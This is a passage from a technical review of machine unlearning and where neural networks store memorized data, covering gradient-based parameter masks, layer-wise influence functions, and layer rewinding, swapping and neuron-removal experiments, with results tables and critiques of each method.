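| LLaMA-2-7B, privacy | Gradient ascent | 96.56 | 2.50 |
| | Gradient difference | 90.38 | 66.02 |
| | MemFlex | 82.95 | 81.80 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, copyright | Gradient ascent | 99.61 | 2.77 |
| | Gradient difference | 99.93 | 63.56 |
| | MemFlex | 100.00 | 80.18 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B, privacy | Gradient ascent | 93.31 | 6.23 |
| | Gradient difference | 95.84 | 57.08 |
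| | MemFlex | 89.36 | 78.17 |

MemFlex retained 15 to 21 points more than gradient difference but forgot somewhat less in the privacy tests. It was also more stable when Tian and colleagues put "You are a helpful assistant" before each question, a change that sharply reduced the performance of gradient difference. MemFlex still damaged the model in the copyright test, where perplexity on the retained answers rose from 1 to about a million, so the model must have assigned some of them almost no probability.

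The main comparisons don't include randomly chosen modules, so part of the benefit could come from training fewer modules. Other researchers have since tested MemFlex and WAGLE on models with known storage locations.

### Allowing for noisy gradients

Computing a gradient over the whole retain set takes a long time, so most methods estimate it from batches of examples. Noise in these estimates can reverse the sign of a small gradient. It also pushes the cosine between two gradients toward zero, which would make modules appear safer to update under MemFlex's criterion than they are.

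Dine, Furon and Faure (2025), in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, build the noise into the mask. They treat unlearning as minimizing an unlearning loss $U$ (for instance, the negative of the forget loss) without letting a second loss $C$ on the retained data rise above its starting value. Their simplest mask allows a parameter to change only if

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial\theta_i}\cdot\frac{\partial C}{\partial\theta_i}>0$$

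When this holds, a small step in one direction reduces both losses. The mask is recomputed for every batch, whereas SalUn fixes it before unlearning starts.

To account for noise, Dine and colleagues assume that each estimated gradient equals the true gradient plus a normally distributed error. If $\hat g_U$ and $\hat g_C$ are a parameter's two estimates and $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_C$ the standard deviations of their errors, the probability that the true gradients have the same sign is

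$$f=\phi_U\phi_C+(1-\phi_U)(1-\phi_C),\qquad \phi_U=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat g_U}{\sigma_U}\right),\quad \phi_C=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat g_C}{\sigma_C}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the probability that both are positive, and the second that both are negative. One version of the mask selects parameters with $f$ above a threshold, which Dine and colleagues set at 0.3. Another, the *focus vector*, multiplies each parameter's update by $f$. If the noise swamps both gradients, $f$ is about one half everywhere, and the focus vector simply halves the step size.

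Suppose all the gradients in the four-parameter example are positive and the unlearning objective raises the forget loss. Then every step that raises the forget loss also raises the retain loss, and the simple sign mask selects no parameters. But if each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the true retain gradient of c, estimated at 0.02, could easily be negative. The probabilities of agreement are close to zero for a and b, 0.42 for c and 0.27 for d, so a threshold of 0.3 selects only c.

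A threshold of 0.3 is lenient because it allows changes even where the two gradients probably disagree. In a network that Dine and colleagues examined during unlearning, the gradients probably agreed for about a quarter of the parameters and probably disagreed for another quarter, and the other half were uncertain. The mask would therefore allow roughly three quarters of the parameters to change.

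The table shows results after ten rounds of forgetting a random 10% of the training data. The forget gap is the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set minus the reference model's, so a positive gap means the unlearned model forgot too little.

| Objective, data and network | Mask | Forget gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeling, CIFAR-10, VGG16 | None | 4.62 | 92.77 |
| | SalUn | 4.70 | 92.80 |
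| | Sign agreement | 2.30 | 92.18 |
| | Probability above 0.3 | 0.45 | 91.69 |
| | Focus vector | 0.41 | 91.71 |
| Gradient difference, SVHN, ResNet-18 | None | 3.13 | 94.75 |
| | SalUn | 2.67 | 94.53 |
| | Sign agreement | −46.14 | 75.99 |
| | Probability above 0.3 | 0.43 | 93.18 |
| | Focus vector | 0.14 | 93.42 |

In the second test, the simple sign mask made the network collapse. Dine and colleagues attribute this to batches in which the estimated signs agreed but the true signs didn't. Both versions that account for noise avoided the collapse. SalUn's mask made little difference in either test.

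The other measures are less favorable to the focus vector. In the first test, a membership inference attack identified 84% of the forget set as training data for the reference, 89% after random labeling without a mask and 77% with the focus vector, which was therefore further from the reference. The focus vector also brought overall accuracy closer to the reference's but lowered the share of forget-set pictures on which the two models gave the same label, from 93.2% to 90.6%. Dine and colleagues tested 360 combinations of masks, objectives, networks and forget sets, but none with a random mask.

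### When the comparison fails

Changing a parameter can raise the retain loss even when its retain gradient is near zero, because the gradient describes only the effect of a very small step. If moving a parameter a distance $x$ from its trained value adds $50x^2$ to the retain loss, the gradient at the trained value is zero, but a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. Most gradients in a well-trained network are small because the network already fits the data.

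If a model were fully trained, comparing forget and retain gradients would not help GRIN or WAGLE choose parameters. At a minimum of the training loss, without a penalty on large weights, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. The forget and retain gradients then have opposite signs and a fixed ratio at every parameter. If a tenth of the data is in the forget set, the average forget gradient is exactly nine times as large as the average retain gradient. GRIN's constant $\epsilon$ would then make it rank the parameters in the same order as SalUn, and WAGLE would give the same order with a very small $\gamma$. In practice the ratios vary, because models rarely reach a minimum and researchers usually compute the retain gradient on a sample or on substitute data. But some of that variation comes from unfinished training, weight penalties and sampling rather than from which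 parameters the forget set shaped.

Selective synaptic dampening avoids this problem because squared gradients can't cancel, but its scores are sensitive to how well the network fits each set. Suppose a parameter matters equally to all the photographs, but the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the forget set and 0.999 on the rest. The squared gradients at the output are about 0.0001 and 0.000001. If the forget set is 1% of the data, its average squared gradient is about 50 times the average for the full data, well above the usual threshold of 10. The method would shrink this parameter to a fiftieth of its value even though it matters just as much to the retained photographs.

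Overlap between forgotten and retained content is harder to fix, because even perfect gradients wouldn't help. Without c, the highest ratio in the four-parameter example is 1, so any change harms performance on the retain set at least as much as on the forget set. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the important parameters overlap considerably when the forget set is a random sample. KnowUnDo has a similar problem by design, because an author's address and awards share a name and probably many of the mechanisms for recalling facts about people. MemFlex still lost about a fifth of the retained answers on KnowUnDo.

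Finally, a developer may no longer have the retained data. Selective synaptic dampening needs them only once, to compute $F_D$ before they are discarded, but the stored values become outdated as each deletion changes the network. GRIN, WAGLE, MemFlex and the masks of Dine and colleagues all need retained examples at the time of unlearning. Substitute text such as C4 is easy to get, but a low gradient on it shows only that a parameter is unimportant for that text. If a model can process Welsh and the substitute text is all in English, the weights used for Welsh may look specialized to the forget set. English-only tests of retained performance would not detect the damage from changing those weights.

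## Where gradients and influence fall in trained networks

Gradient-based masks would be easier to trust if particular data affected particular parts of a network. Researchers have looked for evidence of this by adding up gradients or influence estimates by layer in trained networks, without changing any weights. Most wanted to explain a model's answers or clean up its training data, but their results are also relevant to choosing which parameters to update in unlearning.

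### Influence by layer in large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest network previously studied this way had 300 million. They wrote queries, each a prompt with a fixed answer, and searched for the training sequences that most increased the answer's likelihood.

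EK-FAC, their approximation to the Hessian, ignores interactions between layers, so a sequence's total influence is a sum with one term per layer:

$$\sum_{\ell} q_\ell^\top\left(\hat G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I\right)^{-1}r_\ell$$

Here $q_\ell$ and $r_\ell$ are the layer-$\ell$ parts of the loss gradients for the query and the training sequence, $\hat G_\ell$ is that layer's block of the approximate Hessian, and $\lambda_\ell$ is the damping. The sum covers only the feed-forward layers, not attention.

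For the largest model, Grosse and colleagues averaged these terms over 50 queries, using the 500 most influential sequences for each. The average was almost the same from the bottom of the network to the top. Individual kinds of query had distinct patterns:

| Query | Where influence was concentrated |
|---|---|
| Memorized quotation | Upper layers, nearest the output |
| Simple fact | Upper layers |
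| Math problem, computer code or translation | Middle layers |
| Playing the role of an AI | Mostly middle layers, some lower and upper |

The smallest model had roughly the same patterns, but less consistently.

Grosse and colleagues also ranked training sequences using only a third of the layers at a time. For a query about inflation, the top sequence for the upper third contained "Consumer Price Index", a phrase from the answer. The top sequence for the middle third discussed consumer confidence and the trade deficit but didn't contain that phrase. They conclude that the middle layers deal with more abstract patterns, which they see as agreeing with earlier work that locates knowledge in those layers. The agreement is only partial, because simple facts in their own results were concentrated in the upper layers.

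These shares depend on the query's gradients as well as on how much each layer changed, so a layer that changed a lot contributes nothing if the query doesn't depend on it. Suppose two layers have one weight each, and training on a sequence moved the weights by 3 and 0.5. If the query's gradients are 0.1 and 0.6, each layer contributes 0.3, even though one weight moved six times as far as the other.

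The clean split between layers also depends on ignoring interactions between them, so EK-FAC misses any change in one layer that only compensates for a change in another. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates of total influence against the PBRF, the quantity that influence functions approximate best, but a good match for the total does not show that each layer's share is correct.

More recent studies question the method in general rather than the layer result specifically. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reused one of the 2023 queries on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and got poor results from both EK-FAC and the paper's own method. Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. The search covered only 400 training examples, so it may have included few relevant ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024),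 in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason they give is that changes in a language model's parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behavior.

### Memorized paragraphs in a small model

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, compared text a model can recite with text it can't. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers, and 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens from its training data. They counted 442 paragraphs as memorized because the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the other 50 exactly. For another 12,422, it got at most 10 tokens correct before its first mistake.

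For 50 memorized and 50 non-memorized paragraphs, they computed the gradient of the loss on the second half of each paragraph and recorded the largest absolute value in each component, such as one matrix of one attention head. The non-memorized paragraphs had larger gradients overall, as expected for text the model predicts less well. Their gradients also lay more in the upper layers, and those of the memorized paragraphs more in the lower layers.

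The paper's abstract claims that memorized paragraphs also have larger gradients in the lower layers in absolute terms, but a figure caption claims the opposite. A more detailed breakdown in the appendix supports the weaker claim about how the gradients are distributed, and shows that the distribution changes smoothly as paragraphs go from barely memorized to fully memorized.

The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out from the other components. (Numbering starts at zero, so this is the second layer from the bottom.) An attention head's value matrix determines what information the head takes from earlier tokens. This matrix was also the most prominent when Stoehr and colleagues used a different objective, which raises the loss on a memorized paragraph while keeping the model's predictions on non-memorized paragraphs the same.

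Head 2 attends mostly to rare words. The correlation between a token's frequency and the attention the head gave it was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest. But because they calculated this correlation over all the paragraphs, including those the model had not memorized, the head may help to recognize a memorized paragraph without storing any of its text. Another technique, which copies internal activity from one run of the model into another, identified different components.

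They then tried to make the model forget the memorized paragraphs by training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for the objective. After ten steps, this had removed more of the memorized text than training all the weights did, and had damaged the model's other continuations less. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not work at all.

The failure of the random weights is weak evidence about storage. Stoehr and colleagues used the optimizer Adam, which initially moves every weight by about the same distance $\eta$, however large its gradient. The first step therefore changes the objective by roughly

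$$\eta\sum_{j\in\text{mask}}|g_j|$$

For a given budget, the mask that selects the parameters with the largest gradients maximizes this sum, regardless of where the paragraph is stored. If those gradients are 50 times the average, a random mask of the same size initially has about a fiftieth of the effect.

This argument doesn't explain why the selected weights did better than all the weights together, since the sum over all of them is larger. That result does suggest that a small set of weights is enough to disrupt the recitation of these paragraphs. But when Stoehr and colleagues instead trained the model to give an alternative continuation, the selected weights did only about as well as the full set.

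### Which layers help to rank training examples

Many studies have computed influence from the last layer alone to save time. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* for instead using the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input. They used TracIn, which multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test example at several points during training and adds up the products.

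Their objection to the later layers is that examples often push the same weight in opposite directions. Each example then receives a large influence score although the weight hardly moves. For a group of weights $W$, they measure this with a cancellation ratio:

$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_t\sum_i\eta_t\lVert\nabla_W L(z_i,\theta_t)\rVert}{\sum_t\lVert W_{t+1}-W_t\rVert}$$

The numerator sums the size of each example's push on the weights, and the denominator sums the distance the weights moved between training checkpoints $t$.

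In a small convolutional network for sorting news articles, only 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the embeddings were biases. Their gradients added up to about 627,000, compared with about 559,000 for all the other weights. Yet the biases moved a total distance of only 0.74, compared with 4.37 for the weights. Parameters with large gradients can therefore have very little net change.

Yeh and colleagues also tested each layer's scores by deleting the training examples identified by those scores as most helpful to a test prediction, then retraining the network. If the scores are accurate, the network's output for the correct class should fall after this deletion, and rise if the most harmful examples are deleted instead.

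| Layer used for scores | Cancellation ratio | Change after deleting helpful examples | Change after deleting harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The embeddings did about as well as all the layers together. On a toxic-comment task with BERT, a larger language model, deleting helpful examples changed the output by −0.100 using the embeddings and −0.013 using the last layer. Embeddings can do this well because their gradients pass back through every later layer and so reflect a word's context. Yeh and colleagues caution that their findings about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

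Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the explanation and the recommendation. They deliberately mislabeled some training examples, fine-tuned four language models, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores and fine-tuned again. If the scores come from a well-chosen layer, the removed examples should include the mislabeled ones, and accuracy should improve. The cancellation ratio hardly predicted which layers did well, with correlations between −0.3 and 0.3.

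In Mistral 7B, the largest of the four models, layers 8–15 of 32 gave the best results. The worst choice, usually the classification layer, was 10–15% less accurate. The second quarter of the layers also did best in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, but in RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, the last quarter did best. In Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layers beat removing examples at random.

The ranking also depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. They replaced averaging with a vote, in which each validation example counted against the training examples scored as most harmful to it. TracIn on Mistral's classification layer then rose from 12th place to a tie for first, although the network and its gradients were the same.

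One study measured effects on single predictions and the other measured how well the scores detect wrong labels, so they don't directly contradict each other. Neither measured how far an example had moved the weights in each layer. A layer may be good for ranking examples simply because its gradients differ more from one example to the next.

A parameter can also depend heavily on training examples whose gradients cancel. Suppose two photographs produce equal and opposite gradients for an offset, so it stays at zero. Removing either photograph would let the other move the offset, so it depends on both even though training didn't change its value.

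Scores from different layers can also overlap a lot. In *Concept Influence* (2026), scores from only every fifth or sixth layer of fine-tuned language models correlated above 0.9 with the full scores in all but two settings, where the correlation was 0.6–0.7. Vitel and Chhabra found only weak correlations between early, middle and late layers, but a sample of every fifth or sixth layer includes some of each. A subset of layers can therefore be enough to find the influential examples, even if those examples also affected other layers.

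### The classifier layer in image models

*IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the last layer is sufficient for unlearning in image classifiers, because earlier layers learn general features while the last layer learns what is specific to the task. The method computes the influence of each forget-set example from the last layer, then applies gradient ascent to that layer, giving influential examples more weight. It requires no retained data.

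The error from ignoring the earlier layers has a proven bound, which relies on three assumptions: both parts of the network have well-behaved curvature, interactions between them are weak, and the loss gradients in the earlier layers are small. The last assumption is reasonable near a minimum, but the classifier's gradients are small there too. If both parts have gradients of 0.01, a curvature of 1 and no interactions, the method ignores half of the total influence, even though the error is small in absolute terms, as the bound guarantees.

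The experimental evidence is stronger. Scores from the classifier layer ranked the examples almost exactly as scores from the whole network did, with a rank correlation of 0.992. However, the whole-network scores are also estimates of influence, and such estimates often match retraining poorly. The correlation also measures only how similarly the examples are ranked, not where in the network they have their effects. By contrast, Feldman and Zhang had found that a single layer was not enough to capture the overall influence of training examples.

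When IMU was used to forget a whole CIFAR-10 class, it reduced accuracy on that class to 0.18%, with a test accuracy of 93.38% compared with 94.41% for the retrained reference. Changing the classifier is therefore enough to stop a network from using a label, but the classifier may not have held everything the network learned from the class. IMU leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so any features they learned from the class remain, and a linear probe might detect them.

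### Layer size and scaling

Comparing layers requires combining each layer's gradients into one number, and the method used can determine the result. In the cat-and-dog network, the first layer has 40 parameters and the second has 10. If every gradient has a size of 0.01, the first layer has 80% of the sum, but the two layers have the same average, and the first layer's gradient vector is twice as long as the second's. The concentration of gradients in the late layers of ResNet-18 may also depend on the method, because those layers contain most of the network's parameters.

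The maximum, which Stoehr and colleagues used, tends to be higher for large components because they contain more values that could be extreme. This makes the result for head 2 more notable, because one head's value matrix is much smaller than the matrices in a feed-forward layer.

Rescaling can also shift gradients between layers. In the earlier ReLU neuron example, it reduced the incoming weight's share of the total gradient from 80% to 4% without changing the network's output.

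The layer shares of Grosse and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem because each layer's damping is proportional to its average curvature. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by 10, with a compensating change elsewhere, divides each of the two gradients by 10 and both the curvature and the damping by 100. These factors cancel, so the layer's share stays the same. Rescaling only some of the layer's neurons could still change its share, because the layer has a single damping value.

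### Sensitivity and storage

A weight can have a large gradient even if training never changed it. Suppose a developer gives channel one of the cat-and-dog network random weights and freezes them while the rest of the network learns. The later layer may come to rely on that channel for the hairless cat, so the channel's weights could have the largest gradients for that photograph. But their values would be the same if the photograph had never been in the training set, so their parameter dependence is zero.

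A training example can also strongly influence a weight that ends up with a small gradient, as with the logistic weight that got its entire value from one photograph but had almost no gradient by the end of training. In Stoehr and colleagues' experiment, memorized paragraphs had smaller gradients overall than non-memorized ones.

Influence functions are meant to estimate dependence, so they avoid some of these errors. The frozen channel is still a problem if the calculation includes its weights, because the formula assumes every weight could change. Researchers have therefore also checked gradient norms against experiments that swap layers between networks.

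### Comparing with other data

Suppose the 20 forget-set photographs have, on average, 70% of their gradient in the second layer. That looks like localization, but it means little if other photographs have the same pattern. A test for this could work as follows:

1. For each photograph, divide the length of each layer's gradient by the total for all layers. This prevents badly learned photographs from dominating the average.
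2. Do the same for 20 retained photographs with similar labels, losses and degrees of unusualness.
3. Compare the two averages. Then shuffle the photographs between the groups many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.
4. Measure the original 20 photographs again in a network trained without them.

If the second layer's share averages 69% for the matched photographs, its large share is a general property of the network. If the average is 45%, and shuffling rarely produces such a gap, the pattern is specific to the forget set. It could still come from what the forget-set photographs look like, which the last step tests. If the network trained without them also has 70% of their gradient in the second layer, training on them did not create the pattern.

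Matching the losses matters because a network's fit to an example can affect where its gradients are large. The network without the 20 photographs will fit them less well, so the last step can't remove this difference entirely. Including photographs that neither network has seen helps, because their gradients show how much the two networks differ for other reasons.

Stoehr and colleagues compared memorized paragraphs with others from the training data. The memorized examples they print include web code, newsletter sign-up forms and trademark notices, and the model predicts memorized text better than the rest. The type of text or its predictability could therefore affect the layer pattern. The smooth change from barely to fully memorized paragraphs doesn't rule out either explanation, because the type of text and the loss could also change gradually. Equally predictable notices from outside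 the training data would make a better comparison.

Their search also covered 600 components, 50 in each of 12 layers, and the highest of that many scores will look impressive even if the differences are partly due to chance. Selecting the component on half of the paragraphs and testing it on the other half would address this.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence on both memorized quotations and simple facts was concentrated in the upper layers, so the pattern isn't specific to exact wording. Testing whether memorizing a quotation has its own effect would require quotations in a similar style that the model had not memorized.

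## Experiments that reset, swap or remove parts of a network

Unlike measurements of gradients or influence, some experiments change the network itself. Researchers return a layer to earlier weights, swap layers between two networks or silence single neurons, then check whether the changed network still gives the answers it had memorized. Most of these experiments use training examples with random wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them.

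### The view that the last layers memorize

For some years, the common view in image classification was that early layers learn general features and the last layers memorize exceptions. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) supported this view with *prediction depth*, a measure of how many layers a network needs to reach its final answer. The method classifies a picture after each layer by a vote among the 30 training pictures with the most similar internal activity. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer.

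Mislabeled and confusing pictures had higher prediction depths than typical ones. In a network trained with 40% of its labels randomized, the votes in early layers tended to give mislabeled pictures their true labels, and switched to the wrong labels only in later layers.

Prediction depth, though, describes activity rather than weights. A change to early weights might only slightly change the activity a picture produces, and later layers could amplify the difference until the vote changes. The label would then switch in a late layer even though the network had stored it in an early one.

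In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with some of the labels shuffled and measured how well each layer's activity separated the classes. By the end of training, the late layers grouped the mislabeled images by their wrong labels, but the early layers still grouped them by their true ones. The researchers then rewound one layer at a time of a VGG-16 network, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), to its weights from an earlier epoch. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy to more than 90% of the best value the network had reached during training.

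Gradient sizes would not have identified that layer. The early layers' gradients were at least as large as those of the late layers, and they stayed large until well after the network had memorized the wrong labels.

The rewinding result also doesn't fit the simplest version of the last-layers view. The three fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer kept their final weights throughout, yet whatever they had learned about the wrong labels did little harm once that convolutional layer was rewound.

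### Rewinding and retraining layers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, dispute the view more directly. They changed 10% of the labels in three image sets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST) and trained two ResNets and a vision transformer on them for 50 epochs. They then tested individual layers for memorization in three ways.

*Gradient accounting* compares the gradients from mislabeled and clean pictures in each layer during training. No layer received much more gradient from the mislabeled pictures than from the clean ones. Overall, the mislabeled tenth of the data contributed about as much gradient as the other nine tenths, and the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that learning the wrong labels interferes with learning the right ones.

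When the total gradient is small, its two parts must nearly cancel, as forget and retain gradients do near a minimum. Much of this pattern would therefore appear regardless of where the memorization was. Maini and colleagues report that the total was much smaller than either part, so gradient accounting provides little evidence about the location of memorization.

*Layer rewinding*, which Stephenson and colleagues also used, returns a single layer of the finished network to its state at an earlier point in training. Here the outcome is how many mislabeled pictures still get their wrong labels. Until epoch 30, the network reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels, yet rewinding one layer to a point before then generally left the memorized labels intact. The final layers mattered little. Which layers mattered most when rewound further depended on the network and the data. In ResNet-50,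 the third group of layers was the most important for CIFAR-10 and the fourth for MNIST. The most important layers were largely the same ones that the clean pictures needed.

The two rewinding studies used different networks, datasets, training lengths and measures of success. The important layers varied even within the later study, so both studies' findings could be correct for the networks they tested.

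*Layer retraining* resets one layer to its initial weights, freezes all the others and trains the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, even though the reset layer was retrained without them. The other layers must have contained enough information to reproduce those labels. Maini and colleagues got a similar result for atypical images with correct labels, which suggests that memorization isn't confined to particular layers for these images either.

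If the wrong labels don't return, the result is inconclusive. When Maini and colleagues retrained the fifth layer of an MNIST network, the network reproduced over 70% of the wrong labels partway through training but fewer than 10% at the end. Both solutions fit the clean pictures, and training happened to end at the one without the wrong labels.

### What a reset can prove

Suppose the cat-and-dog network labels the hairless cat "cat" when the evidence from its channels adds up to more than 1, and training on the photograph has made two channels contribute 2 each. If a researcher resets only one of them, the other still contributes 2 and the label stays. Each channel looks redundant when tested separately, but both depend on the photograph, so unlearning would have to change both.

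If the two channels contribute 0.6 each, resetting either one reduces the total to 0.6 and changes the label. Both then look essential, although each holds only half of what the network learned.

If a memorized answer survives when part of a network is reset, the rest of the network can produce it, but the example may still have affected the part that was reset. If the answer disappears, the network needed that part, but perhaps only to pass on information from elsewhere. Resetting a channel that responds to fur could change the memorized label of a hairless cat along with the labels of many other cats. Checking the labels of other photographs helps to rule this out, but a reset layer may also fail only because the layers around it learned to work with its old weights.

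Copying a part into a network that has never seen the example is a better test of whether that part stores the example. If the second network gives the memorized answer, the copied part must have supplied something that network lacked. Replacing a part with the same part of a retrained reference network that started from the same random initialization would measure parameter dependence itself.

### Removing neurons until the label changes

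Maini and colleagues next asked whether memorization is concentrated in a few neurons, wherever those are. For each picture, they ran a search with three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of
$$\ell(x_i,y_i)-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell(x_k,y_k)$$
where the first term is the loss on the picture and the second is the average loss on a random batch of training pictures. The subtraction favors channels that matter for this picture but not for others.
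2. Set the highest-scoring channel to zero (or the highest-scoring neuron, in layers without channels).
3. Repeat until the network gives the picture a different label.

Maini and colleagues averaged the network's output over five noisy copies of the picture to avoid prediction flips caused by tiny, fragile changes. DEL's version of the score multiplies the weight by the gradient, while the formula in their paper uses only the gradient.

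In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the search removed an average of 5.1 channels to change the predicted label of a mislabeled picture, compared with 15.7 for a clean one. For more than 90% of the mislabeled pictures, removing fewer than 10 was enough. Accuracy on the other training pictures was about 10 percentage points higher after removing the channels selected for mislabeled pictures than after removing those selected for clean ones. The selected channels were spread similarly over several layers for both kinds of picture. Maini and colleagues conclude that a few neurons in different layers hold each memorized example.

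But changing one label is much easier than removing an example's effect. A label changes as soon as another label's score overtakes it, so the number of removals needed depends on the original label's lead. If each removal reduces the lead by 0.5, a lead of 2.4 disappears after 5 removals and a lead of 7.8 after 16. These counts are close to the averages Maini and colleagues found, and they could occur even if hundreds of channels contributed to both labels.

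Mislabeled pictures probably have smaller leads. They have high prediction depths, and Baldock and colleagues found that the lead shrinks as prediction depth increases, with a correlation of −0.70 on test pictures. The count for mislabeled pictures may therefore be low because their labels are easily changed, rather than because the network stores them in few places.

The search also stops as soon as the network predicts any other label, whereas a network retrained without a mislabeled picture would usually predict its true label. The search leaves all other weights unchanged, even those the picture shaped. A relearning test might quickly restore the wrong label, or an attack on the network's outputs might still identify the picture as training data.

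### Example-tied dropout

A developer could try to make a network store memorized examples in designated neurons if it doesn't already keep them somewhere convenient. Ordinary dropout silences randomly chosen neurons during training. Maini and colleagues propose *example-tied dropout*, which keeps a fixed share of each layer's neurons always active. Each training example also gets a small set of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that example. After training, the developer silences all of these memorization neurons.

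The table shows the results for a ResNet-9 trained with 10% of the training labels wrong. The fourth column is a rough estimate of how often a network that had never seen the mislabeled pictures would give them the same wrong labels by chance. The estimate assumes that the network would misclassify these pictures as often as test pictures, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

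| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, before silencing | After silencing | Estimate without memorization | Clean accuracy after silencing | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 90.8% | 79.3%, 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 99.0%, 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 95.8% | 89.5%, 89.6% |

By this estimate, silencing the memorization neurons removed almost all of the wrong labels. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 9 points, but most of the newly misclassified clean pictures were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original dataset, so the network had probably memorized them too. A network with ordinary dropout and a sparse network, both with a similar share of active neurons, still reproduced at least 99.5% of the wrong labels.

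The separation gets worse as more neurons are shared. When Maini and colleagues raised the proportion of shared, always-active neurons from 10% to 60%, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.9% to 95.0%, but the share of wrong labels that remained after silencing rose from 2.8% to 6.9%. They silenced all the memorization neurons together, so these results don't show that a developer could delete one person's photographs and keep the other memorized examples.

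This experiment shows that training can confine memorization to chosen neurons, but not that ordinary training does so. *Memorization sinks* apply a similar idea to language models.

### Language classification

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested whether the findings on images carry over to text. They changed 15% of the labels in 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is positive. They fine-tuned four language models with 12 layers each (BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) and compared four ways of finding the layers responsible for the wrong labels:

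- *Layer retraining* resets layers to their values before fine-tuning, freezes the rest and trains the reset layers on clean examples.
- *Layer swapping* replaces layers with those of a model fine-tuned on the original labels, using the same random choices.
- *Probing* trains a small classifier to tell from a layer's activity whether an example is mislabeled. A layer scores highly if the classifier does much better there than one layer earlier.
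- *Forgetting gradients* are the gradients of an objective that raises the loss on the mislabeled examples. A layer's score is the sum of their absolute sizes.

Layer swapping comes close to the direct test of parameter dependence, because the two models differ only in their training labels and the effects of those labels. But the second model trained on the same texts with correct labels, so a swap shows the effect of the wrong label, not of the whole example.

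Before applying the methods, Dankers and Titov checked them on models in which they knew which layers the noisy task had changed. They trained only two layers on that task, at the bottom, middle or top of the model, while training all the layers on a different task. Swapping and retraining almost always ranked one of the two correct layers first. Probing and forgetting gradients did so only slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. For Pythia, forgetting gradients were barely better than guessing, even after Dankers and Titov adjusted them using two other tasks.

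This control is one of the few direct tests of a gradient score against a known location, and it tests only whole layers. A method that can't reliably pick two layers out of twelve is unlikely to pick the right individual weights. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that swapping and retraining had an advantage in this test, because both work on whole layers and the experimenters had confined the wrong labels to whole layers.

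When training on the noisy task could change every layer, memorization was spread across layers. For most combinations of model and task, changing the single most important layer made the model drop fewer than 15% of the wrong labels. In two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined closely with OPT, removing all the wrong labels required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers.

The lower layers mattered more overall, but the pattern depended on the task. They mattered most for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, while higher layers mattered more for topic classification and some hate-speech tasks. To compare tasks, Dankers and Titov calculated a center of gravity, the average layer number weighted by each layer's score. Under retraining, the task rankings were similar across the four models, with an average correlation of 0.85. Memorization tended to lie deeper in tasks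 where the model did better on new data. In a larger version of OPT with 24 layers, the middle layers mattered most.

All these centers of gravity were close to the middle of the model, partly because an average doesn't show how memorization is distributed across layers. The average would be 6.5 for a model that memorized equally in all 12 layers, and also for one that memorized equally in just the first and last.

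Swapping and retraining agreed closely. Despite their failures in the control, forgetting gradients also agreed quite strongly with both methods, but only weakly with probing. Dankers and Titov consider their overall conclusions robust because the methods mostly agree, but recommend against relying on gradients alone.

Replacing the lower layers could have a greater effect because of their position, even if they don't store more of the wrong labels. Dankers and Titov found that a mislabeled example's activations move gradually from its original class toward its assigned one as it passes through the model. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped this movement in every task, while replacing the top six did so in only a few. Replacing layers near the bottom changes the input to every later layer, but replacing layers near the top may come after the activations have moved to the assigned class.

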